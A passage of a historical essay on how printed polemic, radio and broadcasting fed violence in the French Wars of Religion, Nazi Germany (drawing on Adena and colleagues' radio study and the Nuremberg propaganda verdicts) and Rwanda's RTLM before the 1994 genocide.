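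Collections of martyrs' stories made the same case at greater length, and they may have changed how the authorities executed heretics. The historian David Nicholls, whose work Racaut summarises, found that from about 1562 the authorities hanged Protestants instead of burning them. One reason was that public burnings provided material for these collections. Officials also wanted to avoid disorder, and they increasingly regarded Protestantism as a political crime. But hanging left a body, and crowds seized the bodies to mutilate them.

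Catholics also published atrocity books. Richard Verstegan's *Theatre of Cruelty of the Heretics of Our Time*, published in Antwerp in 1587, dramatised the sufferings of English Catholics. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, describes it as an attempt to get Catholic princes, above all Philip II of Spain, to make war on Elizabeth I.

### The tigers of Guise

Protestants also aimed their polemic at the Guise, one of the most powerful families in France. *From Polemics to Wars* (Benedict, 2007) traces a path from these attacks to the outbreak of war.

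The Guise family was long notorious for persecuting Protestants. But newer research, which Benedict finds persuasive, suggests that between 1560 and 1562 the Cardinal of Lorraine sought a compromise between the churches. He was even prepared to remove statues from churches and to give the laity wine as well as bread at communion. His brother the duke was less keen on harsh measures than some other royal councillors.

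Benedict thinks the bad reputation grew largely out of political need. In 1558 François Hotman and Theodore Beza, two leading Protestants, were asking German Lutheran princes to press Henri II for milder treatment of the Reformed churches. The cardinal's job was to tell the same princes that French Protestants did not deserve their sympathy. In letters that March, Hotman and Beza began to describe him as the driving force behind the persecution. The king was at least as eager for it, but critics of royal policy conventionally blamed evil advisers. When François II came to the throne in 1559, the Guise became the dominant advisers, since he had married their niece, Mary Queen of Scots. After Amboise, Protestants had a further reason to vilify the Guise, because they needed to show that the conspirators had never meant to harm the king.

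The pamphlets became wilder over the following months, accusing the Guise family of planning to take the throne as heirs of Charlemagne. Hotman's *Tiger of France* accused the cardinal of incest with his sister and blamed the family for the defeat at St Quentin. People became so suspicious that even an offer to talk counted against the Guise. When the cardinal suggested a national church council to discuss the religious divisions, an Englishman in Strasbourg who knew Hotman reported that it was a trick to cover an attack by 8,000 Italian troops.

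François II's death ended the family's dominance, and the pamphleteers moved on to other subjects. On 1 March 1562, the Duke of Guise entered the small town of Vassy with his men while its Protestants were at worship, and his men massacred them. Protestants said he had planned the massacre, while the duke said he had only gone to complain about the service and that his men attacked after a stone drew his blood. Benedict does not think anyone can now establish which account is more accurate.

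Vassy was one of several attacks on Protestants at the time, but the duke's presence made this one look like the start of a general extermination. Beza and other ministers wrote to the Reformed churches urging them to arm, and Huguenots soon held about a third of the major cities in France. Their manifestos called the Guises "tigers", as the pamphlets of 1560 had.

This is a convincing explanation of why Vassy, and not some other massacre, set off the war. It is less clear how much the pamphlets contributed. Beza had distrusted the cardinal since 1558, before the public campaign began, so the pamphlets did not persuade him. They matter to the argument only if they had prepared the congregations that received the letters. The repeated insults suggest that they had, but those congregations might have armed anyway, because one of the most powerful soldiers in France had just been involved in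 killing their fellow believers, weeks after the crown had promised them freedom of worship. Benedict himself says that the fear of a Guise plot was only one cause, alongside irreconcilable beliefs and the hostile images and armed associations on both sides.

If he is right, in 1560 the printed attacks changed what many Protestants believed about the family, and two years later that belief determined how they interpreted an ambiguous event. The letters then coordinated the response.

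### Pulpits, armies and a weak crown

Printed polemic had a small direct audience. Typical print runs were 1,500 to 2,000 copies, according to EHNE, and Racaut cites an estimate that even in 1615 the most popular pamphlets might have reached 1% of the urban population. Sermons reached people who could not read, and because a whole parish heard them at once, they were better than pamphlets for coordination. Before the wedding of 1572, the preacher Simon Vigor reportedly warned that "God will not endure this detestable union!", according to Christian History Institute's *The Saint Bartholomew's Day Massacre*.

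Preaching and print are difficult to separate because the same men often used both. René Benoist, for example, was a popular Paris preacher and a prolific pamphleteer. Racaut thinks that preachers probably repeated the printed accusations, though he found no written proof. In the rue St Jacques, at least, talk came before print, since the crowd was already calling the women whores months before de Mouchy published anything. De Mouchy gave the rumour a theologian's authority and a long pedigree, and other authors could then copy it.

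Crowds could carry out a massacre, but a civil war also needed commanders and money, which came largely from the nobility. In his 2016 essay, Benedict quotes a Catholic historian of 1579 who blamed the troubles partly on the hatred and ambition of the great nobles. The Amboise conspirators had declared that religion alone would never have made them take up arms. They had a reason to say so, since they wanted to appear loyal, but the leaders of the later wars also mixed religious demands with political ones.

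The weakness of the crown mattered at least as much. Natalie Davis argued in *The Rites of Violence* (1973) that religious crowds imitated official punishments and rioted when they thought the authorities were failing in their duty. Many Catholics saw Catherine's conciliation as such a failure, and Catholic authors said in print that it was. The king could not easily silence these authors, because the Sorbonne and the Parlement controlled the licensing of religious books and opposed his policy. In effect, one party within the state had captured licensing and used it against the king. The crown did not take sole control of licences until 1566.

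In 1572 Charles IX himself ordered the killing of the Huguenot leaders. The historian Barbara Diefendorf argues in Boston University's *The Meaning of a Massacre* that he did so because of rumours about how they would respond to a failed attempt on the life of their commander, Gaspard de Coligny. Hamilton writes in *The massacre at Paris* that the city militia who murdered Coligny and the others cried "the king wills it!" and that thousands of killings followed. Anyone who heard that cry learned that the authorities would permit murder, so it had a coordinating effect without the use of print.

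Years of printed accusations may help explain why so many Parisians acted on the permission, but they cannot explain why this happened in August 1572. Racaut found that Catholic polemic hardly changed between 1562 and 1572.

### Texts and killings

Most of the evidence linking particular texts to particular killings is a resemblance between the two. Benedict describes Catholic crowds who stripped women they knew had attended secret Protestant services and jeeringly told them to show the same "charity" they gave their brethren. "Charity" was a mocking name for the supposed orgies at these services, so the crowds clearly knew the story, but they could have learned it from a book, a sermon or a neighbour.

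The evidence for a parallel case on the Protestant side is weaker. Protestant satire showed priests as greedy cooks who stuffed themselves at the people's expense, and Huguenots reportedly cut open priests' stomachs and filled them with oats for horses to eat. But Benedict's source for the oats story is Verstegan's atrocity book, and Racaut warns that such descriptions may reflect the chroniclers' imagination more than the killers'. Acts that look symbolic may also have had practical reasons, as the historian Mark Greengrass suggested about the bodies that Catholics threw into the river at Toulouse in 1562.

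So many texts survive that it is also easy to find one that matches an atrocity. Denis Crouzet, another historian of the wars, attributes the violence to decades of preaching and writing about the end of the world. He counts several of the Sorbonne's polemicists among those who prophesied it. Racaut read the same authors' attacks on Protestants and found no such prophecy in them.

Even a perfect match would show only that a story influenced how people killed, not how many more they killed because of it. None of these historians compares similar towns that received different amounts of polemic, so nobody can say what share of the killings it caused. Racaut writes in his thesis that the stories "must have contributed" to the violence, but he infers this from their content and wide circulation.

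Racaut later argues, in *Education of the Laity and Advocacy of Violence in Print* (2010), that Henri IV tried to reconcile his subjects by blaming the worst violence on religious radicals, above all Catholic preachers and pamphleteers, and that historians have tended to repeat the charge. The charge suited a king who needed former enemies to live together, since it spared most of them any blame, and this is a reason to be wary of those who blamed print.

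Henri did not invent the accusation, however. Des Gallars accused Catholic writers of rousing the common people as early as 1559, and EHNE notes that the edicts that ended the wars blamed insults for causing them and banned defamatory pamphlets. These witnesses had motives too, but they wrote during the violence or just after it. Racaut's other point in 2010 weakens the case against print more. Many clergy wanted to use books to teach doctrine, but had to compete with a public taste for polemic that printers were glad to satisfy. Some of the hatred in the pamphlets was thus a response to what readers already wanted.

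Banning insults did not end religious polemic. *La juste vengeance de Dieu et du roi*, a study of militant Catholic pamphlets from 1585 to 1629, finds that some writers still cited the St Bartholomew's Day massacre as a precedent and rejected the Edict of Nantes.

### Restraint or escalation

The best sign that Protestant printing restrained Catholic printing is that de Mouchy did not accuse the Protestants of eating babies. Racaut suggests that he left the accusation out because the comparison with the early martyrs was already embarrassing him. If so, the restraint did not last. During the Paris arrests of 1559 and 1560, some children were left on the streets, and preachers said the heretics had meant to eat them. Antoine du Val soon printed the whole story, including the accusation about babies.

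Other exchanges also suggest escalation. As the Protestants got better at answering the charge of orgies, Catholic writers relied more on the charge of conspiracy. When a Protestant *Remonstrance* of 1561 denied that charge too, Benoist repeated it in his reply, and the former Protestant Nicolas Durand de Villegagnon added that the Huguenots wanted to abolish the monarchy. Meanwhile, the Protestant press spread its own dubious charges against the Guise. Walsby (2023), in *The French book world at the beginning of the Wars of Religion*, describes an unprecedented outpouring of polemic in these years, which allowed new printing centres to emerge.

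These rebuttals mostly did not reach the people who believed the accusations. Racaut describes two communities talking past each other. Catholic authors wrote to keep Catholics in the Church and made little attempt to convert Huguenots, while Parisians had to break the law to buy the replies from Geneva. The Protestant writing that did reach undecided Catholics may have repelled them. Bruce Hayes, whose book on the period's satire is the subject of the University of Kansas' *Cruel jokes presaged civil war in Renaissance France*, thinks the Protestants' mockery went too far to win many converts.

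Printers on each side therefore mainly told their own readers that the other side was dangerous. Both sides then armed themselves, which made the warnings look accurate. Amboise seemed to confirm what Catholics had read about Protestant plots, and Vassy seemed to confirm what Protestants had read about the Guise family.

France would not necessarily have been better off with only the Catholic press. Without books from Geneva, the Huguenots might have been too few and too isolated to fight eight civil wars, but the Sorbonne and the Parlement would still have wanted them dead. The Protestant press probably made war more likely, but it may also have helped the Huguenots survive long enough to be worth negotiating with.

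## German radio under two masters, 1929 to 1945

German radio shows what happens when a single medium changes hands, which the French wars cannot show because Catholics and Protestants there had separate presses. From 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War, used the national radio network against the Nazi Party. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the same transmitters were soon broadcasting for him. Towns with good reception therefore heard anti-Nazi messages for three years and then, within weeks, pro-Nazi ones.

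### How the network changed hands

In 1923 and 1924 the Reichspost, the state postal company, joined private investors in setting up nine regional broadcasting companies. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes early programmes of concerts, plays, poetry, popular lectures and sport. Local news consisted of retail prices and police appeals for witnesses. Officials wanted radio to stay out of politics, in a country where the parties had their own newspapers and often their own paramilitaries. The Reichspost took a majority share in a national broadcasting holding company in 1926, and in 1932 Franz von Papen's government removed the private investors.

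In 1929, German nationalists organised a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, which had imposed reparations on Germany. The government responded by introducing political news to radio, slanted in its own favour. It gave airtime to other parties but denied it to the Nazis and the Communists, and news analysis always took a democratic, anti-extremist line. Although the government was defending a democracy, it too had captured radio for one side. Eugen Hadamovsky, who later ran broadcasting for the Nazis, complained in 1933 that rallies had been Hitler's only way to reach the masses.

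President Paul von Hindenburg then appointed Hitler chancellor, after negotiations in which Papen had hoped to constrain the Nazis. Control of radio came with the executive, so the Nazis did not have to seize any stations. Newspapers took longer to subdue, since the new government had to ban them or put pressure on their publishers. Joseph Goebbels wrote of the coming election campaign that radio and press were now "at our disposal". His propaganda ministry opened in March 1933, after the election, and he then told media representatives to work on the 48% who had not voted for the new government. The Nazis evidently did not expect everyone in the studios to be loyal, and they forced out staff they considered politically or racially undesirable.

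The *Volksempfänger*, the cheap "people's receiver", went on sale in August 1933 for 76 marks. Its model number, 301, commemorated 30 January. It helped enlarge the radio audience during the dictatorship, but arrived five months too late to influence the last contested election. People who owned one were also not obliged to listen to Hitler. Weckel, in *Audiences of Nazism*, notes that German radio guides listed foreign stations and their frequencies until the war began. The party organised communal listening and encouraged people to put their sets by an open window during major speeches, but it could not easily tell who was paying attention at home.

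### One set of transmitters, two messages

Adena and colleagues used the change of control to estimate how radio affected the Nazi share of the vote. That share rose from 2.6% in May 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, fell to 33.1% that November, and reached 43.9% in March 1933. The researchers compared places within each election so that they would not mistake the national effects of the Depression for effects of radio.

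They measured access to radio in two ways. One was the share of people in each area who subscribed, which is close to actual listening but is available only from 1931 to 1933 and depends on who chose to buy a set. The other was the predicted signal strength in each locality, which they calculated for every year from 1928 to 1938.

Their first comparison follows the same localities through the three elections from 1930 to November 1932, when radio supported the government. In simplified form it is

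$$V_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta R_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $V_{it}$ is the Nazi vote share in locality $i$ at election $t$, $R_{it}$ is its access to radio and $X_{it}$ stands for other characteristics that change over time. The term $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each locality. It absorbs everything about the place that stays the same between elections, such as its religion or its distance from Berlin, whether or not anyone has measured it. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs swings that affected the whole country. What is left for $\beta$ is whether the Nazi vote did worse than expected in places where radio had recently expanded. It did.

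The second comparison uses the party's gain since the previous election. In September 1930, after radio had switched from apolitical to pro-government, the Nazis gained less where people could receive a signal. In March 1933, after five weeks of pro-Nazi radio, they gained more there.

The reversal is harder to explain by differences between the towns themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Nazi vote rises by 13 points between 1928 and 1930 in a town with radio and by 17 in a town without it. A sceptic could reply that towns near transmitters were more urban and liked Hitler less. If the party then gains 13 points in the first town and 10 in the second in March 1933, the sceptic also has to explain why the town with radio turned to Hitler more slowly in 1930 but more quickly in 1933, just when the broadcasts changed.

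Adena and colleagues also checked whether radio appeared to affect outcomes from before it carried any political news, which would have suggested that something else explained their results. They found no such effect. Based on the differences between places that they could measure, they concluded that unmeasured differences were unlikely to account for the results. Other votes fit the same pattern. The nationalists' 1929 referendum did worse where radio was available, and Hindenburg did better there when he ran against Hitler for president in 1932.

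The March 1933 result is even harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because radio was only one of the things that changed that winter. The Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings and suppressed left-wing newspapers. After the Reichstag fire in February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties, and the police arrested the Communist leaders. If this terror was worse in places that also had good reception, some of its effect would look like an effect of radio. The constant $\alpha_i$ would not remove this bias, because the terror was new. The party may also have had more voters left to win in places where it had previously done badly. The 1930 estimate does not have these problems and is probably more reliable.

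### Votes and seats

Adena and colleagues use the local differences to calculate that, if no locality had received a signal, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the national vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The electoral law gave a party one seat for every 60,000 votes, so the extra 4.1 percentage points would have given the Nazis about 24 more seats, for a total of about 131. The largest party, the Social Democrats, had 143.

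Adena and colleagues suggest that this might have given the Nazis more bargaining power over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930. That is possible, but Hindenburg still refused to make Hitler chancellor in the summer of 1932, when the Nazi party was much larger. The pro-government broadcasts also did not prevent most of the Nazi advance, since the party's vote still rose about sevenfold.

In the March 1933 election, by contrast, radio helped the Nazis. Without radio from that January on, they would have won an estimated 41.0% of the vote instead of 43.9%. The difference is about a quarter of what they gained after November 1932. That is a large effect for five weeks, especially since the campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

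Hitler governed with the conservative German National People's Party (DNVP), and those 2.9 points decide whether the two parties had a majority between them.

| | Actual result | Without radio |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| DNVP vote | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Combined vote | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| Nazi seats | 288 | about 269 |
| DNVP seats | 52 | 52 |
| Combined seats (majority: 324 of 647) | 340 | about 321 |

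The right-hand column assumes that none of the lost Nazi voters would have chosen the DNVP. If only about a sixth of them had, the coalition would have kept its majority, and nationalist voters had few other parties to choose from.

Losing the coalition's majority would probably have made little difference to the dictatorship. Hitler obtained his powers through the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let his government make laws without parliament. The act needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 444 to 94, with support from the Catholic Centre Party. If 19 of its supporters had voted against it, it would still have passed by 425 to 113, well above two-thirds. The 81 elected Communists could not vote because they were under arrest, in hiding or abroad. Radio may therefore have given Hitler a useful claim that most voters had backed his coalition, but he already had the chancellorship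 and the police.

### Members, informers and letter-writers

Elections held under the dictatorship reveal little about what Germans wanted. In November 1933 the Nazis won 92% of the vote, but theirs was the only list on the ballot. Adena and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in other things people did in public or reported to the authorities.

Radio made no difference to Nazi party membership before 1933, but in 1933 more people joined where they could hear Nazi broadcasts. Not all of them can have been converts, since many Germans joined that year to protect their jobs or advance their careers. Hearing the new government on the air every evening might also have convinced listeners that it was there to stay, which would be a coordination effect. Similarly, discrimination against Jews was lower in places with radio than elsewhere from 1928 to 1932 and higher in 1933 and 1934, though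 the earlier estimates are imprecise.

Adena and colleagues counted the Jews whom the authorities deported from each place to concentration camps before 1942, and found more deportations where exposure to radio was greater. They attribute most of these early deportations to denunciations by ordinary Germans, so they treat the number as a sign of how readily people informed on their neighbours. But the count may also include people deported on orders from Berlin rather than because someone denounced them. The police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to camps on such orders after the pogrom of November 1938, and mass deportations from the large cities began in October 1941.

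Letters to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic weekly, are closer to a direct record of individual choice, because nobody had to write to a newspaper. Between 1935 and 1938, places with more exposure to radio produced more antisemitic open letters. But the people who wrote were an unusual group, and a rise in their number does not show that the average listener had changed.

The fourth outcome was the pogrom of 9 and 10 November 1938, known as the Night of Broken Glass, when Nazis and their supporters burned synagogues and attacked Jews and their property across Germany. Adena and colleagues examined it as a further sign of support for the regime, but when they summarise radio's average effects, they report increases only in deportations and letters. A weaker link with the pogrom would not be surprising, because party leaders passed the instructions to local units by telephone, so a town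 could have a pogrom whether or not its residents listened to the radio.

| Outcome | Period | Who controlled radio | Where radio was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Nazi vote | 1928 to 1930 | Weimar government | Slower |
| Growth of the Nazi vote | November 1932 to March 1933 | Nazis | Faster |
| Nazi Party membership | Before 1933 | Weimar government | No effect |
| Nazi Party membership | 1933 | Nazis | Higher |
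| Deportations of Jews | Before 1942 | Nazis | Higher on average |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* | 1935 to 1938 | Nazis | More on average |

### Where the broadcasts backfired

These averages hide large differences between places. Adena and colleagues expected the effect to depend on predisposition, so they needed a measure of how antisemitic towns were before the Nazis had access to radio. They used the pogroms of 1348 to 1350, when townspeople in many parts of Germany blamed Jews for the Black Death and killed them. Earlier research by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had linked those pogroms to antisemitic violence in the same places in the twentieth century. Adena and colleagues also used the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party, and the inequality of landholdings in 1895 as a sign of popular discontent.

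Nazi radio had its largest effects in places with a history of antisemitism or very unequal landholding. It had the opposite effect in places that had had a sizeable Jewish community but no history of antisemitism. Where people in those places could hear the broadcasts, they wrote fewer letters to *Der Stürmer* and the authorities deported fewer Jews. The suggested explanation is that listeners who did not believe what the radio said about Jews thought worse of the government. They might then have been less willing to cooperate with its other policies, and some might even have hidden Jews.

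The refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld had earlier reached a similar finding in the United States. Prompted by the influence that Hitler's propaganda seemed to have, he measured how the 1940 presidential campaign affected voters in Ohio. He found that it mostly activated the predispositions they already had.

The backfire is also the main reason Adena and colleagues think the radio persuaded people. If the radio had only told listeners that the authorities would not punish attacks on Jews, it would have emboldened people in hostile towns who had been holding back. In tolerant towns, where hardly anyone was holding back, it would have made no difference, and would not have made people less likely to denounce a Jewish neighbour than before. A negative effect therefore means that some listeners changed their minds, though not in the direction the government wanted.

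One gap in this argument is that Jews could hear the broadcasts too. If a family with a radio understood the danger sooner and emigrated, or if tolerant neighbours helped it leave, the authorities would have had fewer people to deport from that town and antisemites fewer people to write about, even if no one's opinion of Jews had changed. The argument is also weaker for the hostile towns. Adena and colleagues claim only that at least part of the effect was persuasion, and where many people already hated Jews, permission could account for much of the increase.

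If these findings are right, a captured medium is most dangerous where it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. Constantly broadcasting hatred to a tolerant population may not work, at least over the few years before 1939 that most of these measurements cover. That is only partly reassuring, because the government did not need every town to cooperate.

### Goebbels's boast

In August 1933 Goebbels told the Berlin radio exhibition that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio. The claim about taking power is plainly an exaggeration, since his party could hardly use radio until Hitler was chancellor. The historian Clemens Zimmermann, whom Adena and colleagues quote, thinks that Goebbels's constant claims about his own propaganda misled later historians into believing that it worked. Weckel similarly complains that Goebbels wrote so much,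 and tailored it so freely to the occasion, that one can find a quotation from him to support almost any theory of propaganda.

Other people had reasons to agree with him. At his trial in Nuremberg, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer said that radio and loudspeakers had deprived eighty million people "of independent thought". The claim was convenient for Speer and millions of other Germans because, if true, it made them less responsible for what they had done. Blaming preachers and pamphleteers had been similarly convenient for Henri IV's subjects.

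The ministry's own decisions suggest that it knew radio propaganda had limits. From the end of 1933 it told broadcasters to air more light entertainment alongside political programmes, because bored listeners could switch off or find a foreign station. Weckel reports that since the 1970s historians of everyday life have found that some Germans ignored the propaganda, some wavered, and others needed no persuading because they already shared the party's aims.

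Two studies of the years before 1933 also count against the idea that propaganda was irresistible. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter in Weckel's collection, examines the readers of the liberal publisher Ullstein, whose newspapers opposed the Nazis. Some of these readers voted for Hitler, so they must have ignored their papers' political views. This is consistent with the evidence that pro-government radio reduced the Nazi vote, because hostile media could hold back some voters without stopping the party's rise.

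*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether Hitler's speeches affected the vote. Several German states had thought his oratory dangerous enough to ban him from speaking in public after his release from prison. Between the lifting of Bavaria's ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances, to a total of at least 4.5 million people. Selb and Munzert paired counties he had visited with similar ones he had not, leaving out places close to a rally because the effect might have spilled over, and compared how the vote changed in each.

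It changed by about the same amount. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and the estimate was negative between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains. The largest effect was on turnout in 1930, which fell by 2.4 points near Hitler's early rallies. The Communists seem to have lost most from this, possibly because Nazi violence kept their supporters at home.

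The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and gave 21 speeches. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, the speeches won him one or two extra percentage points in the areas he visited, but he still lost easily.

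Like the signal-strength design, this method can detect only local effects. Selb and Munzert doubt that press coverage spread the speeches' influence much further, because most newspapers were regional and the Nazis' national paper sold few copies. But *Going Viral* (2025) finds that another form of campaigning, Nazi marches through Hamburg, did raise the party's average support. The marches also polarised the city, with some areas turning against the Nazis afterwards, which looks much like the backfire in the radio data.

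Selb and Munzert's result conflicts less with the radio study than it first appears to. They conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party had begun to gain control of the state and the mass media. Their one positive result comes from a week in which Hitler had the campaign almost to himself. Adena and colleagues find that radio began to help him in the weeks when he alone decided what it broadcast. In both cases, the lack of opposing messages seems to have mattered at least as much as how persuasive the propaganda was. From 1933, terror helped keep opponents silent. By that summer the government had banned every other party, closed the independent political press and imprisoned trade union leaders, so it became very difficult to separate the effect of hearing one side from the effect of being afraid to voice the other.

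### Soldiers and the loss of belief

During the war the government also needed Germans to fight. In *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, Barber and Miller (2019) combined records of German soldiers' performance with estimates, based on each man's home district, of how much Nazi radio he could have heard before he served. Soldiers who could have heard more were more likely to be decorated for valour. This held after Barber and Miller accounted for the men's social background, features of the district such as how urban it was, and how much combat the men had probably seen.

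A soldier at the front was far from his home transmitter and from the neighbours who had listened with him, so a lasting change in belief is a more plausible explanation than coordination. But medals are an imperfect measure of courage because officers award them. A man who had absorbed the government's language might have impressed a Nazi superior without fighting harder. The study also concerns willingness to take risks in combat, which is different from willingness to murder civilians.

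Germans' belief in the broadcasts weakened as Germany began to lose the war. Kirwin argues in a thesis on wartime propaganda that the surrender at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942 to 1943 was the propaganda's first real test. Until then, victories had done much to persuade the public. Afterwards people noticed that the official account matched the war less and less, and they turned to rumour, soldiers' stories and foreign stations, although listening to foreign stations had been a crime since 1939. The government still controlled every German transmitter, but it had lost some of its power to make people believe its broadcasts. Even so, the war and the killing went on for more than two years.

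### Radio and the Holocaust

None of these studies measures how much radio contributed to the Holocaust. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, of whom fewer than 200,000 were German. Most of the victims lived in Poland and the Soviet Union, where the killers were SS and police units, camp staff, soldiers and local auxiliaries acting under German state authority. Adena and colleagues studied what civilians did inside Germany, mostly before the mass killing began. Applying their estimates for deportations or letters to the genocide would be a serious mistake.

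Years of broadcasts may also have made Germans across the country more indifferent to the disappearance of Jews, or led officials to expect no protest. Such nationwide effects are plausible, but a comparison of towns would miss them. A small number of men decided to murder the Jews of Europe. They had been antisemites long before they had a radio network, and they wrote the propaganda rather than being persuaded by it.

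### The verdicts on Streicher and Fritzsche

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg judged two propagandists. Goebbels had killed himself the year before. Julius Streicher, the publisher of *Der Stürmer*, had no part in planning the war, and the judges acquitted him of conspiring to wage it. They convicted him of crimes against humanity because he had kept calling for the extermination of the Jews when he knew, from reports in a Swiss Jewish weekly, that it was happening. The judges did not trace any murder to a particular article. The Allies hanged him that October.

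Hans Fritzsche was one of the best-known voices on German radio and had run the propaganda ministry's radio division since November 1942. Radio reached far more people than Streicher's newspaper, but the tribunal acquitted him. The judges accepted that his broadcasts were antisemitic and sometimes false. But they found that he had not urged the extermination of Jews, that nobody had proved he knew the false reports to be false, and that he had not made propaganda policy. They said that in his earlier work with the press he had been "merely a conduit" for his superiors' instructions.

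The Soviet judge dissented because he thought that a man who spread the government's lies to the whole country shared responsibility for the aims they served. A German denazification court also judged Fritzsche more harshly than the tribunal had, and in 1947 it sentenced him to nine years in a labour camp.

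## Rwanda's RTLM: who ran it and what it broadcast

The next major international trial of propagandists after Nuremberg concerned Rwanda. Two of its three defendants had helped to found RTLM, and the third had edited the extremist magazine *Kangura*. Unlike the government ministry where Fritzsche had worked, RTLM was a private company with shareholders and a steering committee. Much of the trial was therefore about who controlled the station.

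### From monarchy to genocide

More than 80% of Rwandans were Hutu and about 10% were Tutsi. They shared a language and lived in the same villages. Under the old monarchy, most Hutu farmed, while Tutsi kept cattle and made up the nobility. But a Hutu who acquired enough cattle could become a Tutsi, according to Kellow and Steeves in *The Role of Radio in the Rwandan Genocide*. Belgium, which took over the colony in 1916, favoured the Tutsi elite and made people carry identity cards that stated their ethnicity.

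In 1959 Hutu revolutionaries overthrew the Tutsi monarchy. Massacres over the following years drove an estimated 150,000 to 300,000 Tutsi abroad. Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu officer, seized power in 1973. His government discriminated against Tutsi, but *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) notes that there was little anti-Tutsi violence or propaganda between 1973 and 1990.

In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees and their sons, invaded from Uganda. Hutu extremists accused Tutsi civilians of helping the rebels and massacred some of them. The RPF also attacked civilians. President Habyarimana had to legalise opposition parties, many of which had Hutu leaders. In August 1993, at Arusha in Tanzania, his government agreed to share power with the opposition and the RPF and to merge the two armies. Hutu hardliners in the government and the army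 stood to lose much of their power under the agreement.

On 6 April 1994 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, killing him and the president of Burundi. Who did it is still disputed. Soldiers began killing opposition politicians and Tutsi within hours, and hardliners formed a new government. Over about 100 days soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. The genocide ended when the RPF won the war in July.

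### The founders

Much of the evidence about RTLM's origins comes from Ferdinand Nahimana, a history professor who had run the state information office until 1992. He testified at length before the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, and the judges set out his account in *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003). He had reason to play down his own part, but he still made damaging admissions.

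Nahimana said that in the autumn of 1992 two friends suggested a station to answer Radio Muhabura, the RPF's station. He also felt that Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, had come under the control of an opposition party. That evening he telephoned Félicien Kabuga, a wealthy businessman, who became chairman of the steering committee. Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a foreign ministry official, drew up the legal documents. He was also a founder of the CDR, an extremist party that did not admit Tutsi. Nahimana took charge of equipment and programmes.

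About fifty people signed the articles of incorporation in April 1993. Nahimana counted among them 39 members of the president's party, the MRND, two members of the CDR and nine people whose party he did not know. Six of the founders were leaders of the Interahamwe militia. Habyarimana became the largest shareholder. Nahimana maintained that everyone had invested as an individual, but called it "undeniable" that MRND members had controlled the company politically from the start.

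RTLM went on air in July 1993, a month before the Arusha agreement. It never had an elected board, because the shareholders could not agree whether each person or each share should carry one vote. The steering committee so continued as a provisional board, and Kabuga, Barayagwiza and Nahimana signed the cheques.

Hitler's government had taken over an existing radio network, but the Rwandan hardliners had to build their own because multiparty politics had weakened their hold on the state broadcaster. They already had an audience. The historian Alison Des Forges, an expert witness for the prosecution, testified that the government had subsidised radio sets in the 1980s and given some to party officials. RTLM's private ownership probably also helped the hardliners, since the station could denounce a peace agreement that the president himself had signed.

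After 6 April it became hard to tell the station from the state. Faustin Rucogoza, the information minister, had been preparing a case against RTLM for the cabinet, but he and his family were murdered on 7 April. The presenters now urged people to "work" with the army and the new government. One later told prosecutors that he had broadcast the registration number of a red Volkswagen because the military wanted the car stopped.

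### Three stations and their listeners

In the summer of 2000 Darryl Li interviewed about 60 farmers and about 30 prisoners who had pleaded guilty to taking part in the genocide. Six years had passed, and the prisoners had an obvious motive to blame the radio. Li spoke no Kinyarwanda, the national language, and acknowledges that he could not win as much trust as such interviews need. His work is still valuable because most earlier studies had examined the broadcasts rather than their listeners.

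Radio Rwanda had been on the air since the eve of independence in 1962, and most of the people Li met had learned much of their country's history from it. But it reported so little about the war that listeners suspected it of hiding the truth. One woman remembered that on the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM gave the news. Many people listened to Radio Muhabura in secret, out of curiosity, but they found it dull, and even RPF soldiers reportedly preferred RTLM. Some listeners also found Muhabura frightening. It called itself the "voice that repatriates", which to a Hutu farmer could mean that hundreds of thousands of refugees were coming back to reclaim their land.

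RTLM's presenters joked, gossiped, played popular music, took telephone calls and interviewed people in the street. The most popular was Kantano Habimana. One farmer said he talked as if his listeners were right in front of him. Noël Hitimana was already famous from Radio Rwanda, where he had greeted farmers at dawn, naming their districts and sometimes people he had drunk with the night before. People considered it a small honour to hear their name.

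RTLM also recruited Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian who had hardly any experience in journalism and spoke no Kinyarwanda. Three weeks before the genocide, he read passages from Machiavelli on air, followed by European classical music. Few farmers probably understood his French, but local officials and other educated people explained it to them, which raised the standing of both. Hutu prisoners and Tutsi survivors told Li that having a white man at the station made it look strong, and perhaps even internationally approved.

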